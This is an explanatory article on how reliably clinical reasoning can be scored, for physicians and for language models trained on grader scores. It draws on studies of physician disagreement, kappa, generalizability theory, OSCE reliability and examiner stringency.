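# Measuring Clinical Reasoning Reliably Enough to Train Medical AI

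## What is clinical reasoning, and why is it hard to mark?

Clinical reasoning is the process of gathering and interpreting information about a patient to reach, and later revise, decisions about diagnosis and management. Medical schools and licensing bodies have long tried to measure it because a candidate can know a great deal of medicine and still manage a patient badly. Developers of medical AI now need to measure it too. They give a language model cases, have physicians or other language models score its answers, and use the scores to test and train the model.

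Clinical reasoning is hard to mark because, in much of medicine, competent doctors disagree about the right answer. When an answer differs from the answer key, the marker has to decide whether it is an error or a different but defensible view, usually from only a page of writing or a few minutes of observed behaviour.

### Thought, performance and decision

Researchers who assess clinical reasoning have often meant different things by it. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) reports that the literature seldom defined clinical reasoning, and that earlier work by the group had found 110 different terms for it. "Judgment", for example, meant gentle handling of tissue in surgery (which assessors measured by the force applied), sound decision making elsewhere in medicine, and the outcome of reasoning in nursing.

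Clinical reasoning can mean a process of thought, a performance that others can watch, or a decision. The decision is the easiest to see, because the candidate writes it down or acts on it. An examiner in the room can also watch the performance, including which questions a student asks a patient and in what order. *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability* is based on the idea that a student who cannot connect findings with knowledge will show it while taking the history. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, normally has only the text of the answer.

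Clinical reasoning can't be observed directly. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, tried to infer it from behaviour. Four investigators each watched ten short videos of simulated consultations at least twice, noting where the doctor's reasoning looked automatic or deliberate. They could not confidently tell which kind of reasoning lay behind a given behaviour, because a doctor might ask a slow, careful series of questions out of routine or make a string of deliberate choices during a quick, fluent conversation. Fluency was also a poor guide to quality. In one of the least effective consultations, the doctor explained the treatment smoothly from start to finish and the patient never spoke.

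Many language models write out their reasoning, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. For this reason, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores only "expressed" reasoning, meaning the use of information, the justification and the proposed decisions that a reader can find in a response to a particular case. A high score is a judgement about that response. It is weaker evidence about how the model will handle the next patient, and no direct evidence about how it produced the answer.

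### Diagnosis and management

Clinical reasoning consists of diagnosis and management, and diagnosis is usually easier to check. A diagnosis is a claim about what is wrong with the patient, and a scan, an operation or the course of the illness may later confirm it. Management means choosing treatment, further tests and follow-up, and deciding how to use scarce resources. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the report of a randomised trial, likens diagnosis to a classification task that often has a single right answer, whereas management often has no right answer and involves weighing the risks of different options. Unlike diagnosis, management also depends on the patient's preferences, such as whether they want an operation for a broken bone.

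A single patient's outcome is also a poor check on whether a management decision was wise. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, allows clots to form in the heart and cause strokes. Anticoagulants help prevent these strokes by making blood less likely to clot. *Anticoagulant use in older persons at risk for falls* (Mitchell, Elmasry and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that doctors must treat 37 people who have never had a stroke with the anticoagulant warfarin for a year to prevent one stroke. Most of the 37 would have done as well without it that year, and one of them may bleed even if prescribing it was the right decision.

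### An older man who has fallen twice

An 81-year-old man takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and has fallen twice in recent months. His doctor can continue the drug, change it or stop it.

The case for continuing anticoagulation is strong. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises doctors not to withhold it solely because of age or risk of falls. *Thromboembolism in Older Adults* cites a modelling study in which an older patient with atrial fibrillation and one further risk factor for stroke would have to fall 295 times a year before the risk of bleeding around the brain outweighed the protection against stroke.

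A doctor who prefers to change the drug can point to randomised trials in which the newer direct oral anticoagulants caused less bleeding inside the skull than warfarin. But those trials did not test the effect of switching a patient who was already stable on warfarin. Mitchell and colleagues found limited evidence on switching, much of it from observational studies in which the reason for the switch may have influenced the result. NICE suggests discussing a switch with patients who are stable on warfarin, while the European guidance that Mitchell and colleagues describe recommended switching only after a patient had a stroke on treatment.

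Stopping the drug has the fewest supporters, and under the English guideline the falls alone would not justify it. But according to the same guideline, the benefit may not always outweigh the danger for people at increased risk of bleeding, and doctors should let personal preferences guide the choice. Patients generally care more about avoiding a stroke than a bleed, but their preferences vary widely. If this man bleeds easily, understands the figures and fears a bleed more than a stroke, a doctor can defend stopping the drug.

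Now suppose that he hit his head in the second fall and is newly confused two hours later. No competent clinician would defend sending him home without a head scan. Confusion lowers his score by at least one point on the Glasgow coma scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness. Patient.info's *head injury*, a clinical reference page, lists a score below 15 two hours after the injury as a reason to scan an adult's head within the hour. Omitting the scan is a critical error, meaning one so dangerous that good performance elsewhere should not offset it. The same patient therefore raises one question with several acceptable answers and another with a plainly unacceptable one, and a scoring method has to handle both.

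Doctors do disagree about patients like him. Nicholls, Brehaut and colleagues sent written cases to Canadian physicians in 2007 and published the results in 2014 as *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*. One case described a woman of 72 with atrial fibrillation, a previous stroke and Parkinson's disease who had fallen three times in a year. For her, 93.2% of geriatricians, 59.2% of internal medicine specialists and 37.8% of family doctors would have prescribed warfarin. More than nine in ten of each group would have prescribed it for a similar woman who had never fallen. These percentages do not transfer to the man of 81, because only about a third of the physicians replied, the question was about starting warfarin rather than stopping it, and the newer drugs and the present English guideline came later. But they do show how much an answer key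 can depend on which specialty writes it.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two doctors give different answers, one of them may be wrong. A doctor who replaces the man's warfarin with aspirin because aspirin seems safer has made a mistake. Aspirin protects against stroke much less well than warfarin does and carries a similar risk of major bleeding.

The two doctors may also disagree because they fill gaps in the case differently. The description above omits the man's kidney function, his blood pressure on standing and how steady his warfarin control has been. If one doctor assumes that the falls have a reversible cause and the other assumes that they will continue, both can reason soundly and reach different answers. They may agree once they have the missing information.

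When evidence is thin, doctors can disagree in ways that more detail about the patient won't resolve. Nicholls and colleagues point out that trials of warfarin often excluded people at high risk of falling, so doctors have to extrapolate from patients unlike the one they are treating.

Finally, two doctors may accept the same facts and the same estimates of risk but weigh a disabling stroke, a fatal bleed or the patient's own wishes differently. In practice, this source of disagreement can be hard to separate from the first. Physicians in the Canadian survey who had seen a patient have a stroke while off warfarin were more likely to prescribe it. They may have come to care more about strokes, which is a difference in weighting, or a vivid memory may have led them to overestimate how often strokes happen, which is a mistake.

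Each source of disagreement calls for a different response in marking. A mistake should lose marks. Missing information is a fault in the case, which should be rewritten. Thin evidence and differing weights make a case contested, meaning that competent, fully informed clinicians defend different answers. Giving the minority view a low mark in such a case penalises a doctor for something a better doctor would not have done differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses a similar division in studying physicians who grade AI answers and also often disagree. It separates "reducible" uncertainty, such as missing context, from "irreducible" medical ambiguity. Bare scores show only that two people differed, so they can't be used to separate the two kinds.

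### How often doctors disagree

Clinicians often disagree even about diagnosis, where there should be a right answer. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the readings of 115 practising American pathologists with the consensus of three experts. Each pathologist read 60 breast biopsies, with one slide per case. They agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time overall, nearly always for invasive cancer but less than half the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal but not cancerous cells. Some of the experts' own initial readings also differed from the consensus they reached after discussing the slides.

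| Consensus diagnosis | Pathologists agreeing with it | Experts' own first readings agreeing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 97% |

Twenty-seven pathologists read the same atypia slide. Nine called it benign, which could lead to no further treatment; thirteen called it atypia, which could lead to closer surveillance; and five called it carcinoma in situ, which could lead to surgery.

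These rates make disagreement look more common than it is in ordinary practice, because the investigators deliberately included many difficult slides and allowed no second opinions. Reweighting the readings to match the mix of biopsies among American women in their fifties gives about 92% agreement. Even with this mix, the expert panel would overturn a diagnosis of atypia more often than uphold it. Elmore and colleagues also had no evidence that the panel's classifications predicted women's outcomes better than those of the pathologists it corrected, so the panel's verdict can't be treated as the truth about the patient.

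Percentages of agreement can also flatter, since two people who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two physicians separately review 100 patients and record whether each patient should stay on an anticoagulant. Each physician answers yes for 80 patients. They agree on yes for 70 and on no for 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance alone, they would both say yes in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both say no in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each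 physician had said yes for only half the patients, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Psychiatry provides many measured values of kappa. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested draft criteria for the American manual of mental disorders by having two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions, neither knowing any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in the clinics. Of 23 diagnoses with enough patients to judge, nine fell below 0.40. Kappa also varied between centres; for bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at one and 0.27 at another. Some of the disagreement arises because patients may tell the second interviewer something they did not tell the first, so the figures reflect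 differences in information as well as in judgement.

Verbal labels for kappa need care because conventions differ. In the field trials, kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good", whereas Borgohain and Mariathas call 0.43 "moderate".

### Reliability and validity

Kappa is one measure of reliability, which is how far a score would stay the same with other cases, other examiners or another occasion. Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning given to a score and the use made of it. A score can be reliable without being very valid. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* notes that clinicians can agree perfectly on which patients have a fever without identifying a group with the same disease. Similarly, a panel of family doctors in 2007 might have consistently marked every decision to give warfarin to a patient with falls as wrong, but those marks would have served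 no useful purpose.

Gordon and colleagues hold that a test is valid only for a particular use with a particular population, and they treat reliability as one part of the evidence for that validity. Evidence that an examination can identify medical students fit to pass a paediatrics course does not justify using it to license paediatricians for independent practice. By the same reasoning, evidence that a score ranks AI models sensibly does not show that it is fit for training one.

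### How a score trains a model

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward signal. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. Training involves far more answers than physicians could mark, so developers often collect a limited set of human judgements, such as which of two answers a physician prefers, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores the answers. Alternatively, an AI grader can score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights.

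The algorithm uses only the score, not the reason for it. Suppose that most of the physicians who supplied judgements would stop warfarin after any fall. The reward model will score that advice a little higher, and each round of training will make it a little more probable, until the language model gives it routinely, even to patients whose stroke risk and wishes are quite different and whose cases no physician marked. An examiner who makes the same error on a student's paper gets one mark wrong and may not change how the student practises. Random errors, too high on one answer and too low on the next, slow the learning but partly cancel over many rounds. Further training against the same reward reinforces an error that is always in the same direction.

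## How many cases does it take to judge a clinician?

A doctor who reasons well about the 81-year-old man's warfarin may still mishandle the next patient, such as a feverish baby or a woman with chest pain. This happens often, so a score on one case reflects the case as much as the doctor, and examiners have redesigned their tests because of it.

### Case specificity

Until the 1970s, according to *Clinical competence* (2007), researchers looked mainly for a general ability to solve clinical problems. The psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched physicians and students interview actors playing patients and think aloud as they went. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that both groups formed one or a few possible diagnoses early in the interview, then gathered information to confirm or reject them. Since both used the same method, it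 could not explain why physicians did better. The difference was that physicians had better hypotheses. Elstein's group also found that how well someone did on one case did not predict how well they did on another.

Elstein called this case specificity. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, an article on teaching and assessing the skill, it is the most reproducible result in the field. The usual explanation is that each case requires different knowledge, and a doctor who knows a lot about hearts may know little about kidneys. In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues set out to test this explanation with a series of simulated patients. Knowledge of the disease is unlikely to fully explain case specificity, because *Clinical Reasoning* also reports little consistency between cases that share a diagnosis.

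### Why long cases failed

Patient management problems were the most ambitious attempt to test reasoning on paper. As *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic and Durning, 2019) describes, an opening scene introduced the patient, and the candidate then chose from lists of questions, examinations, tests and treatments. Each choice immediately revealed its result, which could change the course of the case. Examiners compared the candidate's choices with those of an expert panel and gave weighted points for choosing good options and avoiding bad ones.

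These problems looked much more like practice than a multiple-choice paper did, and from the 1960s to the 1980s licensing bodies relied on both. But a candidate's score on one problem poorly predicted their score on the next, even within the same field of medicine. Each problem took so long that an examination could include only a few. The panels also struggled to agree on the best path through a case, and under some scoring schemes medical students outscored experienced physicians.

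The extra realism of patient management problems also did not seem to capture anything that multiple-choice questions missed, since scores on the two formats correlated strongly. Norcini (1985) noted that both formats had only low to moderate correlations with outside measures of clinical performance, usually instructors' ratings. Such low correlations are hard to interpret, because the two measures may assess different abilities or may both be unreliable. The correlation between two tests of exactly the same ability can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.47 for reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.62.

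Some evaluators had kept looking for a general problem-solving skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who had co-written a book of patient management problems, complaining in 1985 that evaluators were still "pursuing that chimera" despite many contrary studies.

Bedside examinations had the same weakness. In the traditional long case, a candidate takes one patient's history, examines the patient and presents the findings. Daniel and colleagues describe the reliability of a single long case as extremely poor. In the analysis they cite, the case explained almost as much of the variation in scores as the candidate's ability did, and raising reliability above 0.7 took four long cases, each with two examiners. Oral examinations let an examiner probe the reasons behind a decision, which few other formats do, but they also need many cases, with one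 estimate in the same review being ten cases of 30 minutes each. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports that a reliability of 0.80 requires six to ten cases or examiners.

### Many short cases

The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) replaces the one long encounter with a circuit of short, timed stations, each with its own task and usually its own examiner. One station may have an actor playing a patient with chest pain, and another an X-ray to interpret. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, trace the format to Ronald Harden, who published it in 1975 with checklists for scoring.

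Key-features questions do something similar on paper. They skip the routine parts of a case and ask only about the two or three steps that decide its outcome. In an example from Daniel and colleagues, a 48-year-old man develops the worst headache of his life during sex. The candidate must list possible diagnoses and then choose what else to ask and examine. The candidate earns marks for considering a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), asking about its risk factors and examining the nervous system. Candidates usually lose no marks for adding wrong choices, although examiners can penalise a dangerous one.

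Even when each case is short, a reliable examination can take hours. Daniel and colleagues report that high-stakes key-features exams typically need more than 40 cases, or about four hours, to reach a reliability of 0.8. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* gives a reliability range of 0.7 to 0.9 for exams with 25 to 40 cases. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reports reliability coefficients for OSCEs from 0.4 to 0.85, mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. It also describes a surgical OSCE that exceeded 0.8 only with 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each, which leaves little time to explore a candidate's reasoning.

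### Generalizability theory

To decide how many cases an examination needs, examiners have to know where the variation in scores comes from. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach developed, treats each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + candidate + case + examiner + candidate × case + candidate × examiner + case × examiner + remainder

The candidate part is how much better or worse than average this person is across all cases and examiners, which is what the examination is meant to measure. The case part is how easy the case is for everyone, and the examiner part is how leniently the examiner marks everyone. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. Candidate × case is how much better or worse this person does on this case than their general ability and the case's difficulty would predict. This is case specificity. Candidate × examiner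 is how much more leniently or harshly than usual the examiner marks this candidate, and case × examiner is the same for this case. The remainder is everything else, including luck.

The analysis estimates the variance of each part, a measure of how widely it spreads. Averaging over more cases shrinks the error but leaves the candidate variance as it was. If each of *n* cases has its own examiner, the reliability coefficient is:

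G = candidate variance / (candidate variance + error variance / *n*)

The error in G consists of the candidate × case and candidate × examiner interactions and the residual variance. Case difficulty and examiner stringency don't count as error, because they affect all candidates equally when everyone meets the same stations and examiners. This makes G suitable for ranking. When candidates have to reach a fixed standard, a hard set of stations can fail someone who deserved to pass, so case difficulty and examiner stringency count as error too. The resulting coefficient, Φ (phi), is normally lower.

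An invented example shows why the number of cases matters so much. Suppose the candidate variance is 1, the candidate × case variance is 3 and all other relevant error variance is 2. One case with one examiner gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or 0.17. If ten examiners mark the same performance on that case, the other error falls from 2 to 0.2 at best and reliability rises to 0.24. Adding more examiners cannot raise it above 0.25. Ten cases with one examiner each also produce ten marks, but they reduce both kinds of error to a tenth, which gives a reliability of 0.67.

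### Variance in real examinations

Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed PLAB2, an OSCE that international medical graduates take before working in the British health service. It has 18 stations, each with one examiner, who gives up to four points each for data gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills. The data covered 17,604 candidates and 442 sittings. Because examiners moved between stations across sittings, Homer could separate how strict each examiner was from how difficult each station was.

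Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, studied a much smaller examination designed to test reasoning itself. Fifteen Australian osteopathy students each took five ten-minute vivas, or oral examinations. The examiner revealed a case in three stages and asked how the student interpreted the information, what else they wanted to know, which diagnoses they were considering and what they would do if treatment failed. Eleven questions counted towards the score. Each examiner used only one case, so the results can't show whether low scores came from a hard case or a harsh examiner.

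| Source of variation | PLAB2 | Osteopathy viva |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Case | 5.7% | Included with examiner |
| Examiner | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Candidate × examiner or case | Included in remainder | 21.0% |
| Questions and their interactions | Not analysed | 13.4% |
| Sitting | 0.5% | Not applicable |
| Remainder | 66.5% | 37.6% |

In both examinations, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in individual marks. Two-thirds of the variation in PLAB2 station scores was unexplained. This includes case specificity, which Homer could not measure separately because each candidate attempted each station only once. Averaged over 18 stations, the scores still had a G of 0.75 and a Φ of 0.68.

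The viva had a Φ of 0.53, and Vaughan and colleagues calculated that it would need 18 stations to reach 0.80. The large remainder they drew attention to matters less than its size suggests, because averaging over each student's 55 answers cuts it from 37.6% to about 0.7% on the same scale. Variation linked to the examiner or the case adds up to 39.4%, and averaging over five stations cuts it only to 7.9%. Asking more questions about the same five cases would therefore have made the score only slightly more reliable. All of these percentages are rough, though, because the study had only 15 volunteers.

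A Korean study seems at first to contradict this. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) analysed an OSCE that had been reduced from 12 cases to eight, with about 20 checklist items per case. Reliability (G) was 0.71 on the first day. Differences in difficulty between items made up 51% of the variance and differences between cases only 2%, so Park and colleagues recommended adding items rather than cases. Another reason was that two more cases would have required 32 more physician examiners.

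Their own figures do not support the recommendation. An item that is hard for everyone does not change how students rank, so the 51% for item difficulty does not affect G. The relevant figures are 1.45% for students, 2.60% for student × case and 42.58% for the remainder. If these stay the same, doubling the number of items within the eight cases raises G to about 0.76, while spreading the original 163 items over 16 cases raises it to about 0.77. An unlimited number of items on eight cases would not raise it above 0.82.

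It is also worth checking published coefficients against the variances used to calculate them. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a G of 0.93 for an 18-station OSCE that 278 Mexican students took, well above the coefficients of the other OSCEs they cite. But their variances are 17.7 for students and 187.4 for the remainder, which give a G of about 0.63 under the formula above.

### Projecting to a longer test

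Once examiners know the reliability of one test, they can estimate that of a longer or shorter one. The first step is to work back to a single station. If *n* stations have a reliability of *R*, one station has:

r = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

For PLAB2, this is 0.75 / (18 − 17 × 0.75) = 0.75 / 5.25, or about 0.14. One eight-minute station therefore says very little about how a candidate would do elsewhere. The reliability of *m* stations is then:

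R = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 24 stations, this gives a reliability of 24 × 0.143 / (1 + 23 × 0.143), or 0.80. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, describe 0.80 as a common minimum and say licensing examinations need more. Reaching 0.90 would take 54 stations. Going from 18 to 24 stations adds 0.05 to reliability, but the next 30 stations add only 0.10.

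PLAB2 allows 90 seconds of reading time between stations, so 24 stations would take almost four hours. The projection also assumes that the new stations are as good as the old ones and that only the ranking matters. If candidates are judged against a fixed standard instead, Homer's variances imply that a Φ of 0.80 requires about 38 stations.

### Sampling and objectivity

The OSCE is called "objective" because of its checklists and standardised tasks, which its designers expected to make it more reliable than the bedside examinations it replaced. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth compared formats by the testing time they need. The last column below uses their one-hour figures to estimate how long each format would need to reach a reliability of 0.80.

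| Format | Reliability after 1 hour | After 2 hours | Hours needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Key-features questions | 0.32 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| Oral examination on cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| Short oral after an observed consultation | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.5 |

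Each row comes from a single study, and the designs differed, so the table is not a ranking of the formats. The key-features figure is much worse than the four hours that Daniel and colleagues give, and the long case does better here than in their review. The figures do show that a format with little standardisation, such as an oral examination, can be about as reliable as an OSCE of the same length.

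Standardisation and sampling reduce different errors. A detailed checklist may bring two examiners' scores for the same performance closer together, but it can't show how the candidate would have handled a different patient. The OSCE improved on the old long case mainly because its stations were short and candidates moved between them, so each candidate met many patients and many examiners. *The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) concludes that even the "notoriously subjective" oral can be reliable if it samples widely, and that most formats need at least three to four hours of testing.

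Wide sampling also reduces the effect of a harsh or lenient examiner. In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, Homer (2023) estimated that differences between examiners caused about 5% of candidates at a single PLAB2 station to pass wrongly and another 5% to fail wrongly. Over the whole examination, the figures fell to 0.4% and 3.3%.

Realistic examinations therefore need more testing time to be reliable. Burch, Norman and colleagues (2008), in *Are specialist certification examinations a reliable measure of physician competence?*, found that giving more weight to the clinical part of a specialist examination made the overall result less reliable. They proposed keeping the patients in the examination and increasing their number.

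### From candidates to models

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark, a fixed set of cases used to compare AI models. Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 varied cases correctly. If the cases are independent, the standard error (the typical distance between this result and the model's true average) is about two percentage points. If only 20 of those cases concern anticoagulation, the standard error for that skill is about ten points. The benchmark then gives a developer a fairly precise estimate of the model's overall performance but a very imprecise one of how well it handles anticoagulants. Twenty versions of the 81-year-old man with different ages and blood pressures would provide less information than 20 independent cases, because a model that misjudges one version will probably misjudge the others. Like the checklist items in the Korean OSCE, 20 rubric criteria applied to one answer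 do not count as 20 cases either.

Running the model repeatedly on the same cases helps less than it may seem to. It averages out the differences between the model's answers to the same case, but not the differences between cases:

error variance = case variance / cases + run variance / (cases × runs)

More runs shrink only the second term. If the model is always right on some cases and always wrong on the others, a hundred runs on 20 cases still leave the standard error at ten points. Repeated runs do measure how consistent a model is. They also allow a measurement that Homer could not make, because a model can answer the same case again without remembering its first attempt.

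The analogy with examinations has other limits. G depends on how much the candidates differ, so adding a very weak model to a comparison can raise G without making any individual score more precise. The standard error is a better measure for a developer who wants to know how good one model is. Studies of people also don't establish how strong case specificity is in language models, which were trained on a far wider range of text than any human candidate has read, so developers have to measure it in the models themselves.

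Training differs further from an examination because each reward scores a single answer. An examiner treats candidate × case variation as error, since a good performance at one station may not carry over to the next. In training, the reward should capture how well the model handled the particular case. A PLAB2 station score, with a reliability of 0.14, can be a poor guide to a doctor's general ability and still be a fair mark for those eight minutes. Training on more cases broadens what the model learns, but it does not correct a wrong score on any one answer. Correcting that score requires better criteria or more graders for the same answer.

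## How much does a score depend on the examiner?

Two examiners can watch the same candidate with the same patient and give different marks. Part of the gap may come from examiner stringency, a consistent tendency to mark lower or higher than colleagues. Strict examiners are known as hawks and lenient ones as doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe an early case from the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. An analysis published in 1974 examined the results of 367 candidates whom "Examiner X" had helped to mark. Of these, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of other candidates.

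An examiner's low pass rate may reflect weaker candidates or harder cases rather than strictness. Measuring strictness properly requires examiners who have marked the same performances, or who are at least linked through other examiners with whom they share performances.

### Measuring stringency

The physicians' examination that McManus and colleagues studied, known as PACES, has this overlap built in. Two examiners watch each encounter together and mark it independently from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). They see the same patient and hear the same words, so a persistent gap between their marks must come from the examiners. If A has examined with B, and B with C, the paired marks also show how A compares with C, much as tennis rankings compare players who have never met. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks from 2001 to 2004. McManus and colleagues fitted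 a Rasch model, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of the higher mark = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − height of the mark − examiner's stringency

Examiner stringency had a standard deviation of 0.33 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A candidate with an even chance of a pass rather than a fail from an average examiner would have about a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation stricter. Candidates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.87. They accounted for 87% of the variation that the model explained, while examiners accounted for 12% and stations for 1%.

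Stringency followed a bell curve, with hawks and doves at the two ends and most examiners in between. It was also fairly stable. Among the 157 examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, separate estimates from earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60. Age and sex did not explain stringency, and examiners who had marked more candidates were only slightly stricter. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* (Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty, 2014) found no clear link with personality either. Two correlations appeared only after the researchers dropped one of their 12 examiners.

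Examiners matter much more in PLAB2 than in PACES. Homer found that they accounted for 15.9% of the variance in PLAB2 station scores, more than candidates did. When unexplained variation is left out, the examiners' share is almost half in PLAB2, compared with 12% in PACES. This comparison is rough because the two analyses used different models and marking scales. One possible reason for the difference is that PLAB2 examiners work alone. McManus and colleagues suggest that a second examiner in the room may make both more careful.

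PLAB2 examiners also give each performance a single global grade, from 0 for a fail to 3 for good. Examiners accounted for 7.9% of the variance in grades, about half their share of the variance in scores. The grades were still slightly less reliable over the whole examination (a G of 0.69 against 0.75), because more of their variation was unexplained. Examiners who were strict in their scores also tended to be strict in their grades (a correlation of 0.76).

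### Effects on passing and failing

Adjusting the PACES marks for examiner stringency would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. About 2.6% would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing, so the overall pass rate would have risen by only one percentage point, to 47.6%. The effect is small partly because ten examiners mark each candidate, which reduces the influence of any one strict or lenient examiner, as *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out.

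In PLAB2, stringency also affects the pass mark. The examination uses borderline regression, which fits a straight line to candidates' scores at a station against their global grades. The station's pass mark is the score on that line at the "borderline" grade. Differences between examiners add error to the grades, which flattens the line. Because "borderline" is below the average grade, flattening the line raises the pass mark.

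When Homer replaced the observed marks with modelled ones, the average pass mark fell from 46.8% to 43.7% and the pass rate rose from 87.2% to 97.1%. All 1,750 candidates whose result changed went from fail to pass. Homer treats these figures as indicative only. PLAB2's real pass mark is higher than the simplified one in the analysis, and the modelled marks exclude all the error that the model estimated, so the rise in the pass rate does not measure examiner stringency alone.

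In a second analysis of the same data, Homer treated the global grades as free of error and adjusted only the scores. The pass mark then rose by about one point instead of falling by three, and the pass rate went from 84.4% to 87.2%. To correct its results, an examination board would have to choose between these models, and its choice would decide whether hundreds of candidates passed.

### When adding a constant is not enough

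The second analysis also showed that stringency is not one fixed trait. Two examiners can give the same average mark and still treat candidates differently, as in this invented example:

| Global grade | Examiner A's score | Examiner B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 40% | 25% |
| Borderline | 52% | 47% |
| Satisfactory | 64% | 69% |
| Good | 76% | 91% |

Examiners A and B both average 58% across the four grades, but weak candidates do better with A and strong ones with B. Adding the same number of points to all of B's scores would therefore not bring them into line with A's, because the correction has to depend on the grade as well as the examiner. In PLAB2, a typical examiner gave 31% for a fail and 17.5 points more for each higher grade. Homer found that, after accounting for the grades, differences in the score examiners gave for a fail made up 34% of the remaining variance, and differences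 in how many points they added per grade made up another 7%.

An examiner's stringency can also change with the task. Finn and colleagues had 12 examiners mark the same films of six students at five stations, without training them for the study. For hand-washing, the examiners' median marks ranged from 16 to 38 out of 40. One examiner gave the lowest median for measuring blood pressure but the second highest for explaining a prescription. A correction based on this examiner's average would make at least one of those marks less accurate.

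Finally, an examiner may react to a particular candidate (the candidate × examiner interaction in generalizability theory). This is harder to correct than consistent harshness or leniency. If an examiner marks everyone one point too low, adding one point to each score fixes the error. But another examiner might take two points from hesitant candidates and give two extra to confident ones. If that examiner meets equal numbers of each, the errors average zero, and adding a constant will not help. A model could correct this pattern if someone had recorded which candidates were hesitant, but it cannot correct a reaction to one candidate without other data on that person. Neither the PACES nor the PLAB2 analysis could estimate such reactions. Using more examiners reduces the effect of these reactions, unless the examiners all react the same way.

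This also matters for training a model. If one grader scores every answer to a question and the algorithm only compares those answers with each other, the grader's consistent harshness or leniency cancels out. But a grader's dislike of a certain kind of answer still affects the comparison, so training makes the model less likely to give that kind of answer. If different graders score different answers, even consistent harshness or leniency can look like a difference in quality.

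### The previous candidate

A candidate can also lose marks by following a strong performance or gain them by following a weak one, which is called a contrast effect. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments that found this effect in workplace assessments. In one of them, contrast accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for examiner stringency, and changed pass/fail decisions on borderline trainees by 31 percentage points.

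Candidates in an OSCE usually go around the circuit in the same order, so a borderline student who follows an excellent one could lose marks by comparison at every station. Changing the order between sessions should help, but adding stations would not.

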